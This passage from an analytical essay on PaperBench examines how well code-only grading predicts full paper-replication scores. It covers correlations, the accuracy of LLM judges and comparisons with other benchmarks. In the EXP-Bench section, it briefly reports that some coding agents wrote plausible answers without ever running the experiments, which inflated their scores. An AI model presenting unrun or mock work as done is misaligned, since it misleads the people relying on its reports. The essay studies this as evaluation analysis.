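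Hu and colleagues list the code components of eight of these nine agents' full scores as Code-Dev results in a table of earlier systems. Anyone who correlated that column with the published full scores would be comparing part of each score with the whole, from the same runs, while believing they had compared two tests. The code component and the Code-Dev score are nearly equal for o1 with IterativeAgent, but nobody has checked the other eight agents, and an agent that doesn't have to run experiments might spend its time differently.

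### Does better code go with better execution?

Correlating code directly with the other two scores removes the overlap and gives 0.59 for Execution and 0.34 for Result Match. With nine agents, the 95% intervals run from −0.12 to 0.90 and from −0.42 to 0.82, so neither correlation is clearly different from zero. These intervals are also too narrow, because the nine agents use only six models.

An agent can score higher than another on code and still score lower on execution. With BasicAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on code and o1 scored 19.5%, but on execution Claude scored 1.8% and o1 scored 5.7%. The standard errors are 0.7 and 0.9 points, so the execution gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who wanted the model whose code ran more often should have chosen o1, even though Claude also had the higher full score, 21.0% to 13.2%. In this case the full test is a better guide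 than the code-only test only if the developer looks at the breakdown.

Changing the scaffold or the time limit can also move one score without the other. Switching o1 from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent more than doubled its code score, while its execution score went from 5.7% to 4.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Starace and colleagues also gave o1 36 hours with IterativeAgent, three times the usual limit. Its code score barely changed, at 42.4%, but execution rose to 7.4% and results to 1.4%. The rise in execution could be chance, but if it is real, a code-only test would not have shown the benefit of the extra time.

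The rest of the table is more favourable to code scores. In 30 of the 36 pairs of agents, the one with the higher code score also has the higher execution score. Five pairs are reversed, three of them involving o1 with BasicAgent, and one is a tie. Leaving out o1 with BasicAgent raises the correlation from 0.59 to 0.87, while leaving out o1 with IterativeAgent instead lowers it to 0.39. The correlation changes too much when one agent is removed to show whether the relationship is strong or weak.

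The underlying problem is that execution scores were so low. Seven of the nine agents scored below 2% on execution, with standard errors of up to 0.8 points, so many of the differences between them may be noise. On results, five agents scored zero and none scored above 0.9%. A correlation can't be calculated when every agent scores zero, and the data come close to that. Scores near zero also hide differences in ability, because an agent whose experiments fail over one wrong file path can score zero, just like an agent whose experiments are nowhere near working.

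As agents get better at running their code, the overlap between code and the full score should matter less, but it won't disappear. If scores on the other 45% of the weight came to vary as much between agents as code scores do, but were unrelated to them, the correlation between code and the full score would still be about 0.77. Readers could therefore learn little from a between-agent correlation of 0.8 in a future study unless it also reported code's correlation with execution and results separately.

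### Why averaging over papers changes the answer

The footnote's correlation across papers is only 0.48, even though code is just as much a part of the full score there as it is across agents. If this overlap strongly raises the correlation across agents, it should do the same across papers. The main reason for the difference may be that code's share of the weight varies from paper to paper but is roughly constant from agent to agent.

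In an invented example, three agents attempt four papers and none of their experiments run, so each full score is the code score multiplied by code's share of the weight in that paper's rubric.

| Paper | Code's share of weight | Agent X: code, full | Agent Y: code, full | Agent Z: code, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 10, 8 | 20, 16 | 30, 24 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 10, 4 | 20, 8 | 30, 12 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 20, 8 | 40, 16 | 60, 24 |
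| 4 | 0.2 | 20, 4 | 40, 8 | 60, 12 |
| **Average** | **0.45** | **15, 6** | **30, 12** | **45, 18** |

The agents' average code and full scores correlate perfectly (r = 1), but for any one agent, the correlation across papers is 0. Agent X, for example, does better on the code of papers 3 and 4, but its full scores are highest on papers 1 and 3. The averages line up because all three agents face the same four rubrics, so the differences between papers affect each agent in the same proportion. Pooling all 12 pairs of scores would give an r of 0.56, which describes neither relationship and would change if the study included more agents or more papers.

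The same mechanism could explain much of why o1's code scores only loosely track its full scores. Suppose code's share of the weight varies across the 20 rubrics as much as its share of the leaves does (a standard deviation of 21 percentage points), this variation is unrelated to how well o1 codes, and o1 earns nothing outside code. The two scores would then correlate at only about 0.55 across papers, even without random error.

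Random error lowers the correlation across papers further, because each paper's score averages only three runs, while an agent's overall score averages runs on 20 papers. o1's three full runs on the PINNs paper scored 21.4%, 0.0% and 28.9%. o1's overall average has a standard error of only 0.7 points, while the nine agents' averages have a standard deviation of about 8, so noise hardly affects the comparison between agents. Noise accounts for about 15% of the variance in o1's averages for single papers. If the Code-Dev averages are equally noisy, a true correlation of 0.55 would appear as about 0.47.

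That is very close to the footnote's figure, but the match is weak evidence because the interval around 0.48 is wide enough to fit many other explanations, and the true weights may vary less than the leaf counts. Anyone with o1's Code-Dev scores could test the idea by multiplying each score by code's share of the weight in that paper's rubric. If the explanation is right, the adjusted scores should correlate much more closely with the full scores. The low correlation between papers would then result largely from how the rubrics divide their weight, and it would be little evidence of whether o1's better code was more likely to run.

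Papers also differ in how hard it is to get their experiments working, which should matter more for agents that can run at least some of them. Chen and colleagues report full scores for AiScientist with two different models and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a third. Across papers, the pairwise correlations between these three sets of scores are 0.66, 0.81 and 0.82. Papers that are hard for one agent on the full test therefore seem generally to be hard for quite different agents too. A code-only score could reflect how hard a paper's code is to write, but it doesn't directly measure the difficulty caused by slow training runs or datasets that are hard to obtain.

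Results from the nine 2025 agents suggest that a developer choosing between two models can use average code scores to tell which will get the higher PaperBench score. They don't establish whether code scores also show which model will produce working experiments. The 0.99 correlation across agents doesn't help a researcher who wants an agent to replicate one particular paper, because an agent with a high average can still fail on that paper.

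### Testing the fitted line on other agents and on people

The footnote's line, PB = 0.45 × PBCD + 0.05, describes how o1's scores vary between papers. The code components allow a rough test of whether it can turn another agent's Code-Dev average into an estimated PaperBench score. The test also covers o1's 36-hour runs and the best human attempts on three papers.

| Agent or group | Code (%) | Full score predicted by the line (%) | Actual full score (%) | Error (points) |
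|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, BasicAgent | 5.0 | 7.3 | 3.2 | +4.1 |
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 5.1 | 7.3 | 2.6 | +4.7 |
| GPT-4o, BasicAgent | 7.7 | 8.5 | 4.1 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, BasicAgent | 9.8 | 9.4 | 6.0 | +3.4 |
| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 16.4 | 12.4 | 8.5 | +3.9 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 | +0.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 27.5 | 17.4 | 16.1 | +1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4 | 20.9 | 21.0 | −0.1 |
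| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4 | 24.1 | 26.0 | −1.9 |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4 | 37.6 | 41.4 | −3.8 |

For the three weakest agents, the line predicts scores more than twice as high as the actual ones. Its flattened slope makes it cross the vertical axis above zero, so it can't predict less than 5%, however bad the code is. Its predictions for the two Claude agents are good, mainly because their code scores are fairly close to o1's.

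Multiplying each agent's code component by a constant predicts full scores better than the fitted line does. The constant is 0.56, the ratio of o1's average full score to its average Code-Dev score. For the other eight agents, this rule has an average error of 0.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the fitted line. Its largest error, about 2 points too low, is for o1 with BasicAgent, which has the highest execution score of the eight. The rule works, and the between-agent correlation is so high, because these agents earned almost all their points from code. The rule should start to fail as soon as agents earn substantial points elsewhere.

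Both rules fail for excellent code. For a perfect code score, the multiplication rule predicts a full score of 56% and the line predicts 50%, which is roughly what a submission would score if it passed every code requirement and then failed to run. But a perfect replication scores 100% on both tests. To get from o1's averages to that point, the full score would have to rise by about 1.3 points for each extra point of code score, three times the slope of the fitted line. The true relationship must therefore become steeper somewhere above the scores that o1 achieved, but o1's data don't show where.

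The human attempts are the only evidence from 2025 about that region. The line predicts 37.6% for them, and they scored 41.4%. One would expect it to underestimate people who got more of their experiments to run, but three papers are a very small sample. The multiplication rule comes closer, at 40.7%, but probably by accident. Judging by the human scores, code accounts for only 40% to 51% of the weight on those three papers, less than its share across the benchmark, and the extra points for execution and results happen to make up the difference. Between 29 and 37 of the 41.4 points came from code, so as much as 30% of the human score may have come from requirements that Code-Dev doesn't grade, compared with at most 9% for o1 with IterativeAgent.

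## How accurately can code be graded without running it?

The comparisons so far assume that the judge grades code correctly. A weak correlation between Code-Dev and the full test could mean that good-looking code often fails to run, or that the judge often grades it wrongly. To tell these apart, we need to know roughly how accurate the judge is and how much its scores vary from run to run.

### How the judge decides a code requirement

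Starace and colleagues built a judge called SimpleJudge and usually ran it with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. It grades each Code Development leaf as follows:

1. A filter keeps source code, documentation and configuration files, and drops folders that hold installed packages.
2. If the remaining files fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) with 10,000 tokens to spare, the model gets them all. Otherwise it sees a list of file names, ranks them by relevance to the requirement, and gets files from the top of its ranking until it reaches the limit.
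3. The model describes what a correct implementation would look like, compares this with the files, and gives a verdict with reasons. For some papers, it also has reference notes that the agent never saw.
4. A second model, GPT-4o, reduces the answer to a 1 or a 0.

Because the ranking relies on file names, the judge may never read a loss function that an agent put in a file called misc.py. Every leaf that depends on that file could then fail. The judge can also make the opposite mistake and pass code that has all the expected parts but contains an error that would show up only in the log or output files, which it doesn't see for these leaves.

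### How often does the judge agree with people?

To check the judge, Starace and colleagues created JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. Some replications started from scratch and others from the original authors' code. People graded every leaf, and the team treated those grades as correct.

The team measured agreement with F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people also passed, and recall is the share of people's passes that the judge also passed. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it equals 1 for perfect agreement and is low if either proportion is low. These are the averages over the five papers:

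| Judge model | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | All leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| o1-mini | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| o1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

On code requirements, o3-mini got about half of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, compared with two-thirds on execution and nine-tenths on results. Code-Dev therefore keeps only the kind of requirement that o3-mini graded worst. o1, a more powerful model, scored only 0.02 higher on code, which the team thinks may be noise. Result Match leaves are probably easier to grade because a missing output file is often enough to decide the grade, whereas a code leaf may require following the logic through several files.

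Starace and colleagues call 0.72 "acceptable for tracking signal". Whether it is acceptable for estimating a score depends on which way the errors lean, which F1 doesn't show. Suppose people pass 50 of a submission's 100 code leaves, and two invented judges grade the same leaves:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves passed | 50 | 75 |
| Leaves passed that people also passed | 36 | 45 |
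| Precision | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Code score (people gave 50%) | 50% | 75% |

Judges A and B have the same F1, but Judge A's 28 mistakes cancel out and leave the total exactly right, while Judge B inflates the score by half. For o3-mini, precision and recall over all leaves were both 0.83, which shows no sign of a strong bias in either direction, but the team doesn't report them separately for code.

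The low scores of the weakest agents in 2025 provide a partial check on the judge's accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5.0% on code, so even if every pass was a mistake, the judge wrongly passed no more than about 5% of what that agent failed to do. The judge evidently rarely passes missing code. It is more likely to make mistakes on plausible-looking code, which is what better agents write, so code scores may become harder to trust as agents improve.

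JudgeEval is also very small, with only five papers. If F1 on code varied between papers with a standard deviation of 0.1, a 95% interval around the five-paper average would run from about 0.60 to 0.84. Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem*, object that the judge's "rather small evaluation set of twenty studies" makes it hard to tell whether the judge suits other replication systems. Their objection is stronger with the correct number, five. They also confuse the two tests, giving o1's Code-Dev average of 43.4% as the best replication score. Starace and colleagues don't say whether any of the replications came from an AI agent, and code adapted from the authors' repositories may be easier or harder to grade than an agent's.

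### How much of the weak correlation is random error?

Random error in either test weakens the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. Suppose a paper's Code-Dev score X is a true score T plus a random error e, where the true score is the average that the agent would get over endless runs. Its full score Y is likewise a true score U plus an error f. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add to the variance of each score but not to the covariance, which measures how the two vary together:

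cov(X, Y) = cov(T, U)

var(X) = var(T) + var(e)

var(Y) = var(U) + var(f)

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from true scores, so R_X = var(T) / var(X) and R_Y = var(U) / var(Y). Dividing the covariance by the square root of var(X) × var(Y) gives the observed correlation:

r(X, Y) = r(T, U) × √(R_X × R_Y)

The true correlation is therefore the observed one divided by √(R_X × R_Y).

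The reliability of o1's full scores can be estimated from its three IterativeAgent runs on each paper. The variance between runs on the same paper averages 53.5 squared points, and averaging three runs reduces this to 17.8. The 20 paper averages have a variance of 118.8, so their reliability is 1 − 17.8 / 118.8, or 0.85. A single run would have a reliability of about 0.65. The standard errors that Starace and colleagues report would give 0.90 for the averages, but they are too small because their variance formula divides by three, the number of runs, instead of two.

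Nobody outside the team can do the same for Code-Dev without its individual scores. A reasonable guess is that the two tests are equally reliable, since o1's overall averages on them have similar standard errors (0.8 points for Code-Dev and 0.7 for the full test). If so, the footnote's correlation of 0.48 rises to 0.48 / 0.85, or about 0.56, and the code score accounts for 32% of the variation in the full score instead of 23%. The correlation's 95% interval widens to roughly 0.06 to 0.9.

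Run-to-run noise probably explains only a small part of the weak correlation. If the Code-Dev averages were only as reliable as a single full run, the correlation corrected for noise would be 0.65. Their reliability would have to be about 0.42 for the true correlation to be 0.8.

Noise may matter more for the Gemini-3-Flash estimate of 0.49, because each ReproAgent score comes from one run. AiScientist's full scores correlate at 0.90 with IterativeAgent's, so their reliability is probably not much below 0.81 (0.90²). Correcting for that reliability and one of 0.65 for ReproAgent raises the estimate from 0.49 to about 0.68. This correction doesn't remove the effect of comparing two different agents.

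### Mistakes that repeat on every run

Reliability measures consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. If o3-mini misinterprets a requirement the same way in all three runs, the calculation above counts the resulting error as part of the true score.

In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, two judges graded the same 30 submissions. When regrading a submission, each judge gave the same verdict on at least 93% of rubric items. But on one criterion, the second judge passed 12 submissions while the official judge passed six. Most of that disagreement would have remained if either judge had graded the submissions again.

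A judge's consistent mistakes can raise or lower the correlation. If the judge graded code too generously on some papers and too harshly on others, and this affected only the Code-Dev scores, the correlation would fall. But the same judge grades the same code leaves in the full test, so grading one paper's code too generously raises both scores. The errors in the two scores are then related, while the attenuation formula assumes they are independent, so the observed correlation is too high.

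As a rough illustration, suppose the judge's bias on code varies between papers with a standard deviation of 5 points and is unrelated to how good the code is. Code carries about 55% of the weight in the full score, so the same bias would have a standard deviation of 2.75 points there. Removing it from both sets of o1's scores would lower the correlation from 0.48 to 0.43. Nobody knows the real size of the bias, so a sensible correction for the judge's errors could raise or lower the published correlation.

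### Newer tests of judging by reading

Language models are fairly good at ranking whole repositories. For *Paper2Code*, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked first authors of machine-learning papers to rank several AI-written implementations of their own work, then had models score the same repositories from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between o3-mini's scores and the authors' rankings was 0.78 when the model could compare each repository with the official code, and 0.73 when it had only the paper. For GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.71.

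However, some of those repositories differed greatly in quality. One method saw only the paper's abstract, while the team's own system, PaperCoder, planned and analysed the implementation before writing it. PaperCoder averaged 4.60 on the team's scale, and the abstract-only method averaged 2.68. Separating closely matched agents would be harder. The judge that did not see the official code also scored PaperCoder's repositories almost as high as the original authors' own (4.73 and 4.84 for papers from one conference), so its scores left little room to distinguish good code from very good code.

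Models do much worse at finding specific faults. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code from GitHub issues and reproducibility studies. In one, the paper describes scaling and shifting a layer by two learned values, but the code first squeezes both values into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers gave 22 models the paper and the code and asked them to list the mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the known mismatches.

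False alarms were less common for the stronger models. When the researchers checked unmatched reports on 20 papers, 94.1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.7% of those from GPT-5 were correct. A judge with this pattern would err mostly in the agent's favour, by passing code whose faults it missed. Performance also fell as the input got longer, which is a concern for large submissions.

The 46.7% isn't an estimate of how many faults the PaperBench judge catches. That judge checks one stated requirement at a time, which should be easier than searching a whole repository for anything wrong. Also, the hardest mismatches in SciCoQA are details that appear in the code but not in the paper, and a rubric based on the paper is less likely to cover those. But Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded ordinary bugs, so their test leaves out many of the errors that would make a replication crash.

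No one seems to have published a rerun of JudgeEval with a 2026 model. The closest substitute is *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models as judges on pass-or-fail requirements with human labels, including 843 from coding tasks. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met requirements that a judge passes and the share of unmet ones that it fails. On coding, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 85.0%. Human annotators averaged 90.5% against the final labels, so the best model came close to human performance.

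These results suggest that a current model would probably beat o3-mini on JudgeEval, but they don't show by how much. Balanced accuracy and F1 are different measures, and many of the requirements concern tool use or project rules rather than a paper's method. The judges also saw the agent's whole working record, which can include command results, while a Code-Dev judge sees none of it.

Better judges may still be too lenient. *Idea2Plan* (2025) reports a JudgeEval-style test on research plans for 30 papers. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.937, but every model tested passed more bad items than it failed good ones. Some faults may also be impossible to detect reliably by reading code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives the example of web features such as form validation, whose correctness depends on behaviour that can't be reliably established from the source.

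### Why scores from different judges don't fit on one line

Starace and colleagues graded with o3-mini in 2025, and Chen and colleagues graded AiScientist with GPT-5.4 in 2026. Judges differ in strictness, so fitting a new line to all the published scores would mix differences between judges with differences between agents. Adding later results from another judge, such as Claude Opus 4.6, would have the same problem.

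The choice of judge can change scores substantially. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, three judges graded the same saved responses from 14 models. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The 6.9-point gap between the highest and lowest averages was about four times the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

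Judges tend to agree more on rankings than on scores. *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests operational planning, reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between its main judge and each of two alternatives, with a roughly constant offset in scores. Subtracting a constant would still leave errors, because when Claude Opus 5 replaced GPT-5.6 as the judge, Claude Fable 5.1's score rose by 6.1 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 10.8. A similar switch in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols, raised scores by 2.5 to 10.6 points, depending on which model wrote the answers.

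The choice of judge doesn't always matter this much. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 99.6% of verdicts across 22 cybersecurity tasks. At least some of those tasks have short answers, such as true or false, and grading these takes much less interpretation than deciding whether a repository correctly implements a method.

On PaperBench, a change of judge could by itself create the relationship between code-only and full scores that the graph was supposed to test. Suppose two identical agents take both Code-Dev and the full test, but a more lenient judge grades the second agent's code. If this adds 10 points to the second agent's code score, it also adds about 5.5 points to its full score, because code carries about 55% of the weight. The second agent would then appear better on both tests, and a line through the two agents' results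 would have a slope of 0.55, close to the slope across the nine agents of 2025.

The same problem can affect small leads in published tables. Hu and colleagues report a Code-Dev average of 73.7% for ReproAgent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73.5% for DeepCode, another paper-to-code system. They took the DeepCode figure from DeepCode's own report, so a slight difference in how the two teams graded could reverse the order.

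Putting scores from several judges on one scale requires a shared calibration set of submissions that every judge and human graders have scored. JudgeEval could be a starting point, but its five papers are too few to show how a judge's strictness varies between papers. The set should also include work from each agent being compared, because strictness can vary by agent too. A simpler solution is for researchers to publish their submissions with the logs and output files from the full test, so that anyone can regrade them all with one judge without rerunning the experiments.

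## Do other benchmarks find the same gap between code that reads well and code that works?

PaperBench is a single benchmark of 20 papers, and its code score is part of its full score. Other researchers have avoided this overlap by grading the same AI-written code both by reading it and by running it, and keeping the two scores separate. None of them reports the correlation between the two scores across agents, but four studies publish enough paired averages to calculate it.

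### Single functions from research papers

*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple test of replication, in which a model reads a paper and rewrites a function deleted from the paper's repository. It has 100 tasks drawn from 36 language-processing papers from 2024. A function passes only if it gives the same output as the original on all ten of its test cases.

The team also scored how well each model understood the algorithm, without running anything. The model wrote a comment for every step of its solution, and GPT-4o matched these comments to the steps of a reference solution. The score is the weighted share of steps, and of the links between them, that the model got right. These are the results with Sci-Reproducer, the team's scaffold, in which one agent searches the paper while another searches the repository and tries out code:

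| Model | Understanding (%) | Passed all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 81.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 27.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 80.6 | 18.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 79.9 | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.4 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.8 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.8 | 25.0 |

The correlation is 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.70 to 0.71. The configuration with the highest understanding score has the lowest pass rate. However, the understanding scores span only about five points, so small errors could easily reorder them. The score also relies heavily on comments, and a correct comment can sit above incorrect code. A Code-Dev judge should do better because it reads the code itself.

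CodeBLEU, another measure in the same study, does better without running any code. It compares the wording and structure of the new code with the original, and it correlates with the pass rate at 0.88 (0.44 to 0.98), or 0.64 if Claude 3.7 Sonnet is left out. The zero correlation therefore applies to only one way of grading code without running it. CodeBLEU would probably work less well on PaperBench, where agents write whole repositories and can organize them quite differently from the original authors.

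Results with and without Sci-Reproducer show that models can score well on understanding and still write code that fails. Without it, the models averaged 73% on understanding but passed only 5% of the tasks. With it, understanding rose by six points, the pass rate rose to 23.5%, and the rate of syntax errors fell from 80% to 25%. Xiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining syntax errors to incorrect use of other code in the repository. Many models could apparently work out what the function should do but couldn't fit it into the surrounding program.

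*LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 28 similar tasks from 23 papers, with about three test cases each. A model judge and human annotators also read every function and decided whether it was completely correct.

| System | Passed tests (%) | Judge: correct (%) | People: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.9 | 7.1 | 32.1 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 | 25.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 17.9 | 25.0 |
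| o4-mini, OpenHands | 35.7 | 35.7 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1, OpenHands | 32.1 | 17.9 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 25.0 | 7.1 | 21.4 |

GPT-4.1 passed the tests on 12 of the 28 functions, but the judge accepted only two. Yan and colleagues think the judge marked down code that produced the right output in a different way from the original function, which the judge had seen. Grading code by reading it can therefore give scores that are too low as well as too high. The PaperBench judge compares code with written requirements, so it is probably less prone to this mistake.

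The judge's scores correlate with the test scores at 0.23, with an interval from −0.72 to 0.88. Compared with a single prompt, OpenHands, a general-purpose coding scaffold, lowered the test pass rate of all three models, but the judge accepted more of its functions for two of them. With only 28 tasks, each of these changes amounts to two to four functions, so the difference between the judge and the tests may be due to chance.

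### Whole experiments and whole projects

Code-Dev grades whole repositories, which can fail in many more ways than a single function can. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 461 experiments from 51 papers. For each experiment, the agent received a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's repository with the key scripts removed. It had 40 minutes to design the experiment, write and run the code, and draw a conclusion.

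A model judge scored the share of the required components that the code implemented. The testers separately ran the code in a clean environment. The last column in this table gives the share of attempts that ran and were also an appropriate implementation of the experiment:

| Agent | Implementation (%) | Code ran (%) | Ran and was appropriate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands | 35.0 | 33.2 | 14.9 |
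| Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenHands | 26.2 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, IterativeAgent | 20.6 | 25.2 | 5.4 |
| o3-mini, OpenHands | 20.3 | 15.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, OpenHands | 19.5 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, OpenHands | 10.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, IterativeAgent | 10.0 | 18.1 | 0.0 |

In Kon and colleagues' results, implementation and execution scores correlate at 0.59 (−0.30 to 0.93). Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first on both. Claude 3.5 Haiku got a better implementation score with the OpenHands scaffold, but its code ran much more often with IterativeAgent, the scaffold from PaperBench. The team found that OpenHands agents often wrote plausible answers without ever running the experiment, which raised their design and implementation scores. The comparison is imperfect because they ran the code for only some of the tasks, between 56 and 420 per agent.

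The abstract of *EXP-Bench* reports scores of 20–35% on individual parts of an experiment but a 0.5% success rate for complete, executable experiments. Most of this gap comes from requiring several parts to be entirely correct at once, and only a small part comes from requiring the code to run. Among the attempts that the team ran, only 3.7% got both the design and the conclusion right. Also requiring a correct implementation reduced this to 0.4%, and requiring the code to run reduced it further to 0.2%.

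All these scores come from models that are well out of date, and no one seems to have published 2026 results on any of the three benchmarks. Current models would probably do much better. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 wrote working functions in 87.1% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 78.8%, on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method of simulating physical systems. But those tasks are different from replicating a paper, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, warns that high scores on standard software benchmarks don't show that a model is ready for research code, which often requires implementing underspecified algorithms.

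The best paired scores for newer models come from ordinary software projects. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rebuild 480 open-source projects from vague requests and let them put up to 16 questions to a simulated user. The team then ran tests based on the original project's behaviour, and a model critic read the new and original code and scored their similarity in behaviour and design concepts. The last column counts projects in which at least one group of tests produced no output because of a build or runtime error.

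| Model | Semantic score (%) | Tests passed (%) | Projects with a build or runtime failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.6 | 38.2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5 | 37.2 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.9 | 27.0 | 170 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.1 | 26.6 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 21.8 | 127 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 11.8 | 0.8 | 209 |

The correlation between semantic scores and test results is 0.85 (0.13 to 0.98), but it depends almost entirely on MiniMax-M2.5, which is far behind on both measures. Without it, the correlation is 0.15. The critic could tell a very weak model from the rest but was little help in ordering the other five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest semantic score but ranks fifth on the tests, possibly because at least one group of tests couldn't run in about a quarter of its projects, compared with about a twentieth for Claude Opus 4.8.

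Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the critic's scoring. On a sample of 200 projects, its semantic scores correlated at only 0.37 with the average ratings of three human annotators. Averaging over 480 projects should remove most of the random error in a model's score, but it would not remove a consistent preference for one model's style. Only four points separate the top five models, so such a preference could change their order.

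A change that makes code work much better can also lower a reader's rating of its design. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, Peng and colleagues gave GLM-5.1 some of the example tests as files it could run while it worked. Its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, while the critic's score for design quality fell from 43.2% to 38.5%. A developer who saw only the design score would have concluded that the tests did harm, although that score isn't meant to measure correctness.

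### Two errors in opposite directions

Code-only grading is usually criticized for passing code that reads correctly but fails when run. In *EXP-Bench*, the most common causes of execution failure were ordinary ones. Missing or misconfigured software accounted for 29% of failures, and faulty scripts or files for 24%. These failures make the code score look too high.

The opposite error is code that runs but doesn't implement what was asked. An agent might train a network with the wrong loss function, or leave a placeholder where a data-cleaning step should be. The program would still finish and print a number, so it would pass a check that only tests whether the code runs, though a careful reader might catch the mistake.

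The second error appears to be very common. The percentages in *EXP-Bench* imply that the code ran in about 246 attempts, but only about 56 of those (23%) were also appropriate implementations. Amazon Nova Pro with OpenHands got its code to run on 15 of 56 tasks and got none of the 15 right. Kon and colleagues point out that even mock code can run successfully.

General programming benchmarks show similar results. In *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a test of data science code, 32.9% of solutions ran but gave a wrong answer, while 20.4% stopped with a runtime error. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), agents rewrote existing programs. At least 95% of the new versions compiled, but they passed only 30% to 48% of the tests.

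Wrong behaviour also seems to become a more important problem than build or runtime failures as models improve. On *ICAE-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 produced at least one wrong output in 387 projects and had a build or runtime failure in only 25. For MiniMax-M2.5, the figures were 89 and 209. A code-only test can't detect most environment problems, but it has some chance of detecting a wrong method. If this pattern holds for paper replication, stronger agents may fail in ways that a good judge could find by reading the code.

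In *SA-Bench*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied how generated code departs from a paper, starting with PaperBench's code-only grading. They ran an agent on five development papers, read the judge's explanations for 312 failed requirements and sorted the failures into four kinds. They then wrote 1,491 specific claims about how to implement 30 papers from 2025. GPT-5.5 scored the code from 12 combinations of model and scaffold on each claim, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 1 (faithful).

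| What the code gets wrong | Example | Average score on such claims |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Wrong threshold or layer width | 0.29 |
| Method | A step of the algorithm replaced or left out | 0.24 |
| Order of steps | Two training phases swapped or merged | 0.19 |
| Experimental protocol | A dataset, baseline or metric missing | 0.16 |

The overall average was 0.22, and the best combination scored 0.30. Nine of the 12 combinations scored highest on numbers, and almost all scored lowest on experimental protocol, probably because copying a number is much easier than building a complete evaluation. The other three combinations, all using one of the two weaker models, scored highest on method.

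About 39% of the judgements were zeros. Hu and colleagues searched the judge's explanations for keywords and attributed 41% of these zeros to code that used the right terms but did something different, and 16% to stubs or placeholders. The method is rough, and about a third of the zeros fell outside its main categories. Still, the results suggest that agents often attempt a requirement and get it wrong, which is harder for a judge to notice than a missing file.

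*SA-Bench* also concludes that scaffolds built to get code running do little to make it faithful to the paper, but its evidence is weaker. Although moving from BasicAgent to OpenHands raised the two strongest models' scores by less than 0.02, BasicAgent could already run commands, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running code. The researchers also never ran the finished repositories, so they have no paired scores and can't say how many of the unfaithful implementations would have run, or how much the mistakes would have changed the results.

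### Why a successful run can mislead

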